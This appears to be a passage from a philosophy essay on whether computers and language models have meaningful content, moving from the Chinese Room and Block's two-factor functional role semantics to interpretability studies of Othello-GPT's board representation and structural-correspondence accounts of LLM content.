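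Searle accepts that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines. He holds that brains produce thought through their causal powers, and he concludes that an artificial thinker would need powers equal to a brain's. As he says, this conclusion is trivial if "equal" only means equally able to produce thought. He also allows that Martians made of different stuff might think. His argument therefore rules out anything that thinks solely because of its program, but leaves open whether something made of silicon could think.

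### The system and the robot

According to the systems reply, the system as a whole understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. He is only one part of it, along with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, explains why a functionalist would say this. The man does the job of a computer's central processor, which wouldn't be intelligent by itself even if the computer were.

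Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle says that even if the man now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, only the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. The Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He thinks the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the question in dispute. He adds that if inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things.

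A system inside the man could understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a simulated computer can crash while the computer running it works perfectly. But this shows only that the system might understand Chinese. To give us a reason to think it does, a functionalist needs to explain how the symbols get their meaning, without implying that the processes in a stomach have meaning too.

The robot reply imagines the computer inside a robot, with a camera that lets it see and limbs that let it act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects this reply with causal theories of reference, on which words refer to things because of causal links to them. Searle points out that anyone who gives this reply has conceded that manipulating symbols isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and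 some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

His point about the concession is fair, but many functionalists can make that concession without difficulty. His other answer is less convincing. The man doesn't know what the symbols mean, but a causal theory doesn't require him to, any more than it requires a nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain to know. He also can't internalise this system by memorising the rules, because the camera, the legs and the hamburgers would still be outside him.

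Searle has a harder case for functionalists. He imagines a program that copies the pattern of nerve firings in a Chinese speaker's brain, and a man who carries it out by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, where each connection corresponds to a synapse. Searle finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. Functionalists who think the pattern is enough for understanding have to accept that they could. Those who also require links to the world can say that these pipes aren't connected to the right things, because they receive only Chinese text.

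### How rules could give "and" its meaning

The word "and" is the easiest case for functional role semantics, which explains what a symbol means by its role in the system that uses it. Suppose a machine stores sentences that it treats as true, and some of them contain an unfamiliar symbol, #. It follows these rules:

- If it accepts P and accepts Q, it can accept P # Q.
- If it accepts P # Q, it can accept P.
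- If it accepts P # Q, it can accept Q.

It is hard to see what else # would need to mean "and", since there is no object called *and* for it to be connected to. Block says the special status of such inferences is what matters. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke calls them "primitively compelling", meaning that they seem obviously right without our deriving them from anything else. *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* traces the general approach to Rudolf Carnap in the 1930s and Wilfrid Sellars in the 1950s.

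Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, treats "if" in a similar way. Suppose a system stores the sentence "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". The arrow means "if … then" when, for example, adding "Felix is a cat" tends to make the system add "Felix is an animal", and adding "Felix is not an animal" tends to make it add "Felix is not a cat". The system also tends to search for "Felix is a cat" when someone asks whether Felix is an animal.

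Many of a symbol's effects, such as using up ink or memory, have nothing to do with its meaning. A symbol's conceptual role includes only the causes and effects that matter to inference, decision and similar processes. Block compares it to the culinary role of herring, which leaves out whatever herring do that has no bearing on human dining. To avoid circularity, one has to pick out the relevant causes and effects without mentioning what the symbols mean.

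The approach also fits many scientific words. Students of Newton's mechanics learn "force" and "mass" by using them together to solve problems, not from definitions that use only words they already know. Block thinks this is also why a modern chemist can't understand the old theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, without learning some of its language.

### Water and cold

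It is less clear how inferences could give "cold" its meaning. The enriched thermostat, which has sensors in several rooms and can lower blinds and order fuel, might store the symbol COLD next to KITCHEN and infer from this that someone in the kitchen will complain, and that it should turn on the heating unless the room is empty. Such rules give COLD a much richer role than a single switch has. But suppose we install identical copies of the program in two houses. Even if the two KITCHEN symbols have the same role inside their machines, they refer to different kitchens.

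Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment raises the same problem for "water". Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different substance from H₂O that looks and tastes the same. You have a double there who is identical to you particle for particle, if we ignore the water in your bodies. When your double says "water", she refers to XYZ. Everything inside your two heads is the same, so what is inside them can't determine what the word refers to.

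In response, Block divides meaning into a symbol's conceptual role inside the head, which he calls narrow meaning, and its relation to things outside. You and your double share only the narrow meaning. Suppose your trousers catch fire next to a swimming pool. You think that water puts out fires, and you jump in. Your double does the same beside a pool of XYZ. According to Block, the narrow meaning that your thoughts share helps explain why you both jump.

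Narrow meaning also helps to determine what a word refers to, because it fixes what the word would refer to in each set of surroundings. If *f* is the function that corresponds to the narrow meaning of "water", then

*f*(Earth) = H₂O

*f*(Twin Earth) = XYZ

The word "I" works similarly. It refers to whoever is speaking, so you and I use it by the same rule but refer to different people.

Block also argues that psychologists need narrow meaning. In his example, a bus carries passengers from both planets. If we classify beliefs only by what they refer to, the Earth passengers believe that water is wet and their doubles don't. Yet this difference doesn't come from their genes or from anything that has ever affected their senses, and it has no effect on their bodies. It would be strange for a psychologist who studies why people differ to count it as one of their differences.

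Jerry Fodor accused Block of assuming that if we subtract meaning's relation to the world, what remains is still a kind of meaning. Subtracting colour from redness doesn't leave colourless redness. Block replied that narrow meaning only needs to be part of what determines meaning, so it doesn't matter much what we call it.

Block says that narrow content doesn't involve truth or falsity. If a machine's symbols had only narrow content, then, nothing would determine when its supposed beliefs were true. On his theory, a belief's content depends partly on its role inside the machine, but the machine also needs the right relation to the world.

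### Short arms and long arms

Block describes the roles in his own theory as "short-armed", because they stop at the skin. Gilbert Harman's roles are "long-armed" and extend into the world. On Harman's view, a concept is the concept of red partly because it is involved in perceiving red things, and a concept is the concept of danger partly because of how it affects action. He therefore doesn't need a separate theory of reference, since what a concept refers to is already part of its role.

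Block doubts that Harman's account is simpler. He imagines that someone from Earth crash-lands in a lake on Twin Earth and radios home that he is surrounded by water. His word "water" is now connected with XYZ in perception and action, so Harman seems committed to saying that the message is true. To avoid this, Harman appeals to the context in which the traveller normally uses the word. To explain how someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still refer to elms, he appeals to experts who can tell them apart. Block suspects that Harman will end up putting a whole theory of reference into the outer part of his roles. If we then cut the roles off at the skin, we get Block's two factors, and the disagreement is merely verbal.

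The appeal to normal context matters for machines. The two household robots, one trained among rain and the other among sprinklers, have identical circuits and now stand in the same hallway. Their roles, even long-armed ones, are the same if they include only what the robots are connected to now. If the roles also include the contexts in which the robots normally worked, the robots' states can differ in content, but then history partly determines that content, as in teleosemantics.

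Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked what holds the two factors together in a two-factor theory. They asked why a sentence couldn't have the role of "Water is greenish" but be true just when 3 is a prime number. Block replied that anyone who believes in both roles and truth conditions faces this question, whatever they think meaning is.

Block's earlier paper has a more useful answer, which is that the way we reason with a word shows what kind of connection to the world determines its reference. Suppose we learned that Moses was really an Egyptian fig merchant who made up the story of the burning bush. We would say that Moses hadn't done what the Bible says he did, not that Moses never existed. So we use the name for whoever stands in the right causal relation to our uses of it, whether or not he fits our descriptions. Block concludes that conceptual role determines how reference works, though it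 doesn't determine what we refer to.

### A war or a game of chess

Computers make it especially clear why internal role isn't enough to determine meaning. In his 1978 paper "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother", Fodor observed that the same program could be simulating either a war or a game of chess. Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, describes the paper as an attack on artificial intelligence in general and procedural semantics in particular. Procedural semantics, the computer scientists' version of functional role semantics, explains meaning by the procedures a system uses on its symbols.

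For example, suppose a program stores a number for each position in an eight-by-eight grid, with the positions numbered from 0 to 63. It changes the number at position 10 from 3 to 0, and the number at position 46 from −1 to 3. If the grid represents a chessboard, with 3 standing for a white bishop and −1 for a black pawn, the bishop has moved four squares diagonally and captured the pawn. If the grid represents a battlefield in a crude simulation, with 3 standing for an armoured brigade and −1 for an enemy infantry unit, the brigade has advanced and destroyed the unit. We could study every step the program takes without finding out whether it represents a chess game or a battle.

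The point also applies to real programs. In *Why we view the brain as a computer*, Shagrir (2006) says that the states of the chess program Deep Junior stand for chess positions because we interpret them that way, and that we could have given them very different contents.

Even "and" is affected. Schweizer, in *Cognitive Computation sans Representation*, describes a machine that handles only the symbols 0 and 1. It behaves as follows:

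| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If 1 means *true*, the machine computes "or", because the output is true when at least one input is. If 0 means *true*, it computes "and", because the output is true only when both inputs are. Schweizer thinks that which of these the symbols mean depends only on how we choose to read them.

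This seems to contradict the idea that inference rules give # its meaning, but those rules are about what the machine *accepts*. If we replace "accepts" with "rejects" throughout, we get the rules for "or". Someone who rejects both P and Q should reject "P or Q", and someone who rejects "P or Q" should reject P and reject Q. The rules therefore determine the meaning of # only if something else distinguishes accepting a sentence from rejecting it. The machine's behaviour could do this. If it has a robot body and fetches an umbrella when "it is raining" is in one store, but not when it is in the other, we have some reason to think the first store contains what it accepts. State functionalists already appeal to this kind of role to explain what makes a state a belief.

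Causal links to the world can also help us decide whether the program represents the war or the chess game. Suppose we connect the program to a camera above a chessboard and to an arm that moves the pieces. A white bishop on a square now makes the program store 3 at the matching position, and when the program moves the 3, the arm moves the bishop. The 3 has no such causal link to a brigade. Extra connections narrowed down what the enriched thermostat's states could be about in the same way.

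These causal links leave open whether the number 3 stands for the bishop, the bishop's image in the camera, or anything shaped like a bishop. Internal role helps here again. Suppose someone's sleeve hides the bishop, and the program leaves the 3 where it is, plans moves for the bishop, and predicts that the camera will detect it when the sleeve is gone. The program is then treating the bishop and its image differently, which favours the bishop as what the 3 stands for. Both factors are therefore needed, since causal links rule out the war and the program's inferences help to rule out the image.

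### Fodor's library and Dretske's ice cream

Fodor's paper also contains a joke about procedural semantics. Suppose the meaning of "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" were an instruction to find out whether the sentence "Napoleon won at Waterloo" occurs in a certain book in the New York Public Library. The question would then be about a sentence in a book rather than about Napoleon.

Block agrees that this is a good objection to anyone who thinks procedures on symbols determine what the symbols refer to. But on a two-factor theory, the other factor determines reference. He gives the same reply to Dretske, who said that you can't get ice cream without putting in cream, however fast you turn the crank. For Dretske, the cream is the relation between a system's inner elements and the situations they stand for. Block includes this relation in his theory, along with conceptual role.

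Fodor thought that the relation to the world was enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* describes his view that most simple concepts have no parts and get their content from informational relations to things in the environment. One of his reasons was that people with very different evidence can share a concept. Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from an early age, could think that water tastes great, although none of her thoughts about water were connected with seeing or hearing it. Fodor says that he and Keller shared the concept of water because both of their concepts were connected to water. A two-factor theorist can say this too. It means that a computer without a tongue might still have thoughts about water, provided it is connected to water in some other suitable way.

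### Mistakes in arithmetic

Beliefs can be false, and functional role semantics has trouble explaining this. Suppose a calculator prints 5 when we enter 57 + 65. We would normally say that it was adding and made a mistake, since the answer is 122. But Saul Kripke asked what distinguishes someone who makes this mistake from someone who correctly applies a different function that matches addition everywhere else but gives 5 for these two numbers. If the role of "+" includes everything the calculator does with it, printing 5 is part of that role, and the calculator seems to have made no mistake.

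According to Block, some philosophers appeal to people's dispositions to correct themselves. But two people who meant different functions by "+" might also correct themselves in all the same ways. Others hope to define an idealised role that ignores errors, as the laws of free fall ignore friction. They then need a way to say which parts of the actual role to ignore that doesn't already rely on what "+" means.

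We can settle the matter for an ordinary calculator by asking what its makers wanted, but this gives its symbols only derived content. Another machine might check its own answers. Suppose it also works out 57 + 64, gets 121, calculates that one more should be 122, and replaces the 5. Its own way of working now gives us some reason to call the 5 a mistake. This doesn't completely answer Kripke, because some stranger function always fits the corrections too, but the same is true of people.

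### If every inference counts

Another difficulty is deciding which inferences contribute to a symbol's meaning. Suppose you infer "that is dangerous" from "that is a tiger", but your friend, who has met only tame tigers, doesn't. If every inference counts, you and your friend mean different things by "tiger", and slightly different things by every word you connect with tigers, such as "zoo". The view that every inference counts is called holism, and it seems to imply that no two people share any beliefs, and that two computers that have stored different facts don't either.

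Hartry Field's definition of conceptual role shows how far this goes. It uses P(A | C), which is how probable someone takes A to be on the assumption that C. Two sentences, A and B, have the same role for a person if and only if

P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every sentence C.

Suppose she then learns that E is true. Her new probability for A on the assumption that C should be her old probability for A on the assumption that both C and E. Since "C and E" is also a sentence, A and B already had the same probability on that assumption, so they still match now. Two sentences that mean the same to her will therefore go on meaning the same. But someone who hasn't learned E will usually assign different probabilities, so hardly any of his sentences will have exactly the same role as hers. The definition also requires an unrealistically good memory. Harman calculated that keeping track of thirty pieces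 of possible evidence would take about a billion conditional probabilities, since there are 2³⁰ ways of combining them.

One way to avoid holism is to count only some inferences towards a word's meaning. These might be the inferences that hold by virtue of meaning, such as the one from "bachelor" to "male". But W. V. Quine argued that there is no scientifically respectable line between these and inferences that depend on facts about the world. Block adds that if we leave out facts like purring, the inferences that remain for "cat" may be the same as those for "dog". Paul Horwich suggested counting the inferences that explain the rest of a word's use. That seems better, and for a program we might be able to find out which rules play this role, although there may be several equally good explanations of what the program does.

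Block would rather replace sameness of meaning with similarity. You and your friend have similar enough concepts of tigers for most purposes, just as people can have similar political views without agreeing on everything. This idea is attractive but not straightforward to apply. You and a computer both infer "dangerous" from "tiger" only if the computer has a symbol that means something like "dangerous", so we need to match up the other symbols before we can compare the roles of "tiger". Long-armed roles make this easier because we can start with symbols that respond to the same things.

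A related objection concerns compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. This principle helps explain how we can understand sentences we have never encountered. Fodor and Lepore imagine someone who thinks rattling snakes are especially dangerous. She infers "this is dangerous" from "this is a rattling snake", but perhaps not because of anything she would infer from "this is rattling" or "this is a snake" alone. If that inference is part of the meaning of "rattling snake", the meaning doesn't come from the parts.

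Someone who counts only some inferences as part of meaning can say that the inference about rattling snakes expresses a belief about snakes and isn't part of what the words mean. A holist can reply that a word's role includes what it does in combination with other words. In Block's version, a word's meaning is a pair of sets, one of all the inferences to sentences that contain the word and the other of all the inferences from such sentences. The inference about rattling snakes is then already part of the meanings of "rattling" and "snake". But this makes the principle trivially true and doesn't explain how anyone understands a new combination, which Block admits it isn't meant to do. The first reply is more useful for a computer. If a thermostat has a special rule that cold together with damp means mould, we can treat the rule as stored information without changing the meaning of COLD.

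### Does computing already require content?

If Piccinini is right that a computer's states need not have content, then having a computational role isn't enough to give a state content. A defender of functional role semantics can accept this and claim only that some roles give states content, such as those that include inference, perception and action. The program that could be about either war or chess lacks most of these.

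Eric Dietrich argues instead that we can't explain a computation without attributing content to it. Dietrich, in *Semantics and the Computational Paradigm in Cognitive Psychology*, was replying to Stephen Stich, who wanted to remove content from scientific psychology. One of Stich's complaints was that we ascribe beliefs by judging how similar other people are to ourselves, so that we have trouble with anyone very unlike us, such as a very young child. Dietrich argues that computer scientists use a better method. They start with a function F that a system computes, and break it down into simpler functions that they already understand:

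F = gₙ ∘ … ∘ g₂ ∘ g₁

The system applies g₁ first, then g₂ to the result, and so on. For example, suppose a thermostat averages readings from two sensors. It receives 10010 and 10100, produces 100110, and then drops the last digit to get 10011. If we read these patterns as binary numbers, it has added 18 and 20 to get 38, then halved that to get 19. Here g₁ is addition and g₂ is halving. Without the interpretation, we could describe each change in the patterns, but we wouldn't have explained how the thermostat finds an average.

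Dietrich also argues that we need content to recognise errors. A telephone receiver turns electrical signals into sound waves. If it produced the sound of "goodbye" whenever it received the signal for "hello", that would be an error, but we could recognise it as one only if we had interpreted the signals. He concludes that computers are, in an important sense, not just manipulators of formal symbols.

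Schweizer holds almost the opposite view, that content is extrinsic to computation, because a machine carries out its procedure in the same way whatever its symbols mean, even if they mean nothing. His example is a simple machine that checks whether strings of symbols, which need not be about anything, follow the grammar of an artificial language. He accepts that we can't tell from the machine that handles 0 and 1 which logical function it computes, but thinks this is a separate question from which computation it carries out. He extends the argument to people, saying that if the mind is a computer, it's "pure syntax all the way down", and content is at most a convenient description that theorists add from outside.

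Dietrich seems right that interpretation can explain something that a list of physical changes doesn't, but his examples don't show that the content belongs to the machine. He describes an error by the telephone as an unwanted output, and we are the ones who don't want it. Schweizer is right that the grammar-checking machine needs no content to compute, but content isn't superfluous just because a mechanism could run without anyone interpreting it. Nerve cells don't respond to the meanings of thoughts either, and if that showed that content explains nothing, it would count against human beliefs as much as a computer's. Schweizer may accept this consequence, but anyone who doesn't needs another reason to think that a computer's states lack content.

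### Borrowed meaning

The usual reason is that a computer's symbols get all their meaning from people. *Syntax, Semantics, and Intentionality* illustrates this with a letter in which Jane writes that Tom is sprinkling salt on his French fries. The marks mean something only because Jane used them to express her thought and a reader can understand them, so their content is derived. According to sceptics, a computer is just a more complicated letter that rearranges symbols before passing them on to its users. Searle likewise says that whatever meaning a computer seems to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it.

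Block uses different terms for a similar distinction. The words on a page have "inherited" meaning, because we have to translate them into our own inner representations to understand them. Some inner representations have "autonomous" meaning, because we understand them without translating them into anything else. He describes a calculator that converts the decimal numbers we type into binary, calculates in binary, and converts the result back into decimal. The calculator doesn't translate its binary numbers into any further code before using them, but this isn't enough to show that they have autonomous meaning, because it is doubtful that the calculator understands anything.

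Still, some computers differ from a letter because their symbols don't need a reader to have effects. If everyone who could read Jane's letter died, her sentence about Tom would have no further effects of the relevant kind. But the enriched thermostat's COLD would still respond to cold rooms and lead to warmer ones even if no one were left who could read its code. An engineer could replace the word "COLD" with "X47" throughout the program, and it would work the same way. So if X47 is about the cold, this can't be because of what the English word means.

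People can set up a connection between a symbol and the world that no longer depends on their interpretation. Parents and teachers help to connect a child's words to the world, but the child's thoughts don't mean only what those adults intend. Likewise, the fact that people connected a program's sensors and wrote its rules, which sceptics can point out, doesn't show that its states mean only what those people intend. An interpreter has to decide whether the program with no camera is about war or chess, so any content its states have about either is borrowed from the interpreter. Much less is left for an interpreter to decide when the program can see and move the pieces.

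This is a case for original content only if functional role semantics, perhaps with some help from history, is the right theory. Searle would say that the camera and the arm give the program no understanding. Block's support for extending his theory to machines is also limited, because he says he is willing to settle for a theory of human meaning alone, which wouldn't explain what meaning is in general. A computer without the roles he describes might then mean something in another way, and we couldn't tell from his theory whether it did.

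## A network trained on Othello moves that encodes the board

The car's imaginary computer developed a state, F, that tracked low fuel, although no engineer had planned it. Something similar has happened in real networks. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model's internal activity encoded the board.

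In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the middle. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so we can't tell its current colour just from who played it.

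The network received only lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or any information about the board, and learned to predict the next move. It had 60 possible inputs, one for each square outside the middle four, and each input started as a list of random numbers, so nothing marked B4 and C4 as neighbours. It got no reward for winning. One version learned from 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games.

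On new games, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had just memorised games, the researchers trained a new one without any games that opened with C5, which make up a quarter of the game tree. The new network's error rate on the usual test games was still only 0.02%.

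### From information to use

As the network processes a list of moves, each of its eight layers produces 512 numbers, called activations, for each move. Li and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from these numbers. At the best layer, the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. Similar probes on a network with random connections were wrong about 26% of the time, and always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

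This shows that the activations carry information about the board, but the list of moves carries it too. The moves and the rules together determine the position, so the probability of the position given the moves is 1. A list of moves on paper therefore meets even Dretske's strict definition of information. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a probe that learned the rules in its own training could in principle recover the moves from the activations and work out the board from them. The poor results on the random network are evidence against this, but they don't show that Othello-GPT uses the information.

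Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score has no fixed meaning. He compares it with a floor, which is how well one can predict the answer from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, which is how well one can predict it from the whole input:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one of his experiments, a network learned to combine the results of several studies. When he changed the kind of data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data had become less informative, while the network's representation was no worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered about 78% of the range between them before the change and 82% after it.

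In Othello, the list of moves shows which squares are occupied, because players never remove discs. We therefore learn little from a probe that finds the empty squares. Garg also re-examined four published claims about what language models represent, including the claim about Othello boards. He found that some held up against a floor computed from the text alone, but the text itself largely explained others. His method measures information and doesn't test whether a network uses it.

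To test whether the network uses this encoding, Li and colleagues gave it part of a game, chose one square, and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from a white disc to a black one. They then let the network continue, repeating the adjustment at later layers, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If there were N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted the legal moves it had missed and the illegal ones it had included. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone.

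They also tried 1,000 edited boards that can't occur in any legal game. The network averaged 0.06 errors with editing, compared with 2.59 without it. This is the paper's most impressive result, because the network can't have learned which moves usually follow boards that no training game could reach. It must use the encoded board, or something closely tied to it, to work out the moves.

Changing what the activations indicate about a square changes the predicted moves as the rules require. The encoding is therefore unlike the words of Dretske's soprano, whose meaning is irrelevant to their shattering the glass.

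### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues needed fairly complex probes because their linear probes, which only compute a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes work if the labels "black" and "white" are replaced with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe was right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for "black" and "white".

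A black disc on D3 is encoded as "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" when White is, so the encoding changes every turn even if the disc stays the same. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine the encoding with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do because it only adds weighted numbers. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same "mine" and "yours" encoding, and reports that a linear probe could read it even in a one-layer version of the network.

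Each label corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction:

*x′* = *x* + *αp*

Here *x* is the original list of activations, *p* is the direction, and *α* determines how far to move along it. Changing the activations this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc by the same method reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

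The discovery also helps to settle what the states are about. The complex probes identified black and white discs with up to 98.7% accuracy, so their scores alone gave little reason to prefer "mine" to "black". But legal moves depend on whose disc is where, so the later layers need that information to predict them. If content depends on what a state's consumers need, as Millikan holds, this is a good reason to think the states represent discs as mine or yours.

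The network computes the board state partly through first-layer components called attention heads, which copy information about which squares players have used. Some heads draw only on the current player's earlier moves, and others only on the opponent's. After this step, a probe can distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the network has a spare copy of the board. A linear probe on the fifth layer was 99.4% accurate. When the researchers removed the directions this probe used and trained a new one, accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance for three labels. Linear probes may have missed a copy, but the result makes it easier to say which state is the vehicle of the content.

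*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) notes that squares and colours are distinct concepts, a distinction that a collection of separate probes doesn't reflect. This matters because Fodor claimed that thoughts have recombinable parts. If the network encoded "D3 is mine" and "E3 is mine" in unrelated ways, it would have 64 labels for squares but no concept of a disc being mine.

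### Larger models and untidy rules

The result also holds for other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, and the features were very similar across models.

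Even if the models have similar internal states, they may not all represent the same thing. Landau and Keren criticise a similar inference in the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", according to which large models come to have similar representations because they all approximate the same reality. Researchers measure this similarity by checking whether two models represent the same pairs of inputs similarly. But two models could match on this measure because both represent discs, or because both represent patterns in lists of moves. Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 reanalysis that found that larger models provide more opportunities for accidental similarity. Correcting for this removed many of the reported effects.

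There are also signs that Othello-GPT doesn't always work from a complete board. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Most of the empty squares may be legal moves late in the game, so the network may be able to predict legal moves without working out the whole board. Editing the encoded board in end games still changed the predicted moves as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors.

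Goldstein and Levinstein cite work by Lin and colleagues suggesting that the network uses thousands of narrow rules, not a few general ones, to get from the board to its moves. They also cite Vafa and colleagues, who used stricter tests on several tasks and found that networks can perform well even when their internal models are not very coherent. These findings cast more doubt on whether Othello-GPT reasons about the board as a person would than on whether it represents the board. Even a narrow rule such as "if this disc is mine and the next one is yours, that square is legal" uses the encoded discs.

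### Five conditions on representation

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy five conditions that various theories place on representation.

Models satisfy the information condition if their activations carry information about the world. Besides the Othello probes, Goldstein and Levinstein cite probes that recovered the locations of places and the dates of events from Llama-2. They also mention "activation oracles" from 2026, which are language models trained to answer ordinary questions about another network's activations. Because an oracle is itself a capable model, it may be hard to tell how much of an answer comes from the activations and how much from the oracle's own inference. The evidence that models satisfy the condition is very good, but the condition is weak, since fuel gauges satisfy it too.

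Their evidence is strongest for causal efficacy, which requires that the states affect what the system does. Besides the Othello edits, they describe a test with the words "I ate these". A model normally predicts "apples" next. A researcher can change its encoding of "these" from plural to singular and check whether "apple" becomes more likely. In 2025, researchers traced chains of intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When it wrote poetry, features for rhyming words became active before it wrote the line that led to them. It also combined separately stored facts to answer questions, and it used much of the same circuitry for a concept in English, French and Chinese.

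Fodor also requires representations to affect behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning, and the evidence that Othello-GPT meets this condition is mixed. Li and colleagues measured how much editing each square in the network's encoding of the board reduced the probability of the predicted move. For the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal, which looks like reasoning from the board to the move. But Goldstein and Levinstein concede that the rules of Othello are much like a grammar, and that modelling them may not amount to modelling how the physical world works.

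Their other evidence includes a study of how GPT-4 decided whether something was a mop. An object's shape and how someone used it mattered more than its maker's intention, as they do when people make the same judgment. But the researchers hesitated to conclude that GPT-4 had a causal model of mops, because they had tested only its answers. On the other side, models often failed to infer "B is A" from "A is B", and GPT-4o and similar models failed simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle about a birthday. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations may be present but very complex and sensitive to context. That is possible, but if we say it whenever a model reasons badly, no failure can count as evidence against the condition.

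The structural condition requires relations among the inner states to mirror relations among the things they represent. One study gave GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1, with examples labelled by direction. After examples of only north and east, GPT-3 could also label south and west. When Li and colleagues plotted the directions that their Othello-GPT probes used for the squares, neighbouring squares formed a rough grid. A random network also produced a grid, though a more jumbled one, so this is only moderate evidence that Othello-GPT meets the condition. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone can't determine what a state represents, because many different things can share the same structure.

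The last condition, from teleosemantics, is that the states result from something like selection. A language model's training changes its connections in the direction that reduces error, whereas mutations in evolution are random. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters, and they seem right, because teleosemantics is concerned with why a useful state persists, not how it first arose. But training must have favoured this particular state because it tracked the board, not just shaped the network as a whole. That is plausible for Othello-GPT, since it has to predict legal moves and its predictions change when researchers edit the encoding.

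We could be more confident if researchers had tracked how the encoding developed during training, as they did with a network that learned addition on a clock face. That network first memorised its examples, then developed a general method, and finally lost the memorised answers.

According to the "stochastic parrots" objection, language models don't represent the world because training rewards them only for predicting words. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may help a model predict words. Othello-GPT shows how, because the easiest way to predict legal moves is presumably to track the board. For a model trained on ordinary text, it is harder to tell whether training favoured tracking the world or tracking what people say about it.

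### Matching the world or matching the text

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) examines this question for models that process only text. Williams's example of a structural correspondence is a rat's place cells. Each cell fires when the rat is in a certain place, and cells for neighbouring places have strong connections. More generally, inner states correspond to outer things when we can match each state *a* with a thing *f*(*a*) so that a relation holds between states *a* and *b* when a certain relation holds between *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*).

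Such correspondences are easy to find. Patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog doesn't represent asteroids. Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence. The relation between its inner states has to affect its processing, and it has to succeed because that relation matches something outside it.

He finds some evidence that relations between activations do affect processing. When a model completes a pattern that pairs countries with their capitals, it seems to add a list of numbers to its activations, which changes "Poland" into "Warsaw". When researchers added the same list as the model was about to name another country, it turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37% of cases.

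It is harder to show that the match with the world explains the model's success. The names of similar colours tend to occur in similar contexts in text, so a model might rely only on patterns in how people use colour words, and match the colours themselves as a side effect.

What counts as success also depends on training. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". A model trained only to predict text succeeds if it outputs "Warsaw". Williams thinks a model further trained on human ratings of its answers can have the task of giving true ones, because raters reject some answers for being false. This may be too generous, since raters can reward only what seems true to them. Raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would favour "Warsaw", like the mechanics who copied their labels from a faulty fuel gauge.

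Williams proposes an experiment to separate the two possibilities. People may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Researchers could edit a model so that its activations more closely matched either the actual capitals or the most common word pairs, and see which edit improved its performance more. In a similar experiment in 2023, Chen and colleagues pushed a model's activations for a city's name away from the city's true coordinates, and the model got worse at identifying the city's country. But they didn't test the effect of matching word patterns instead, and they scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models had learned only to predict text.

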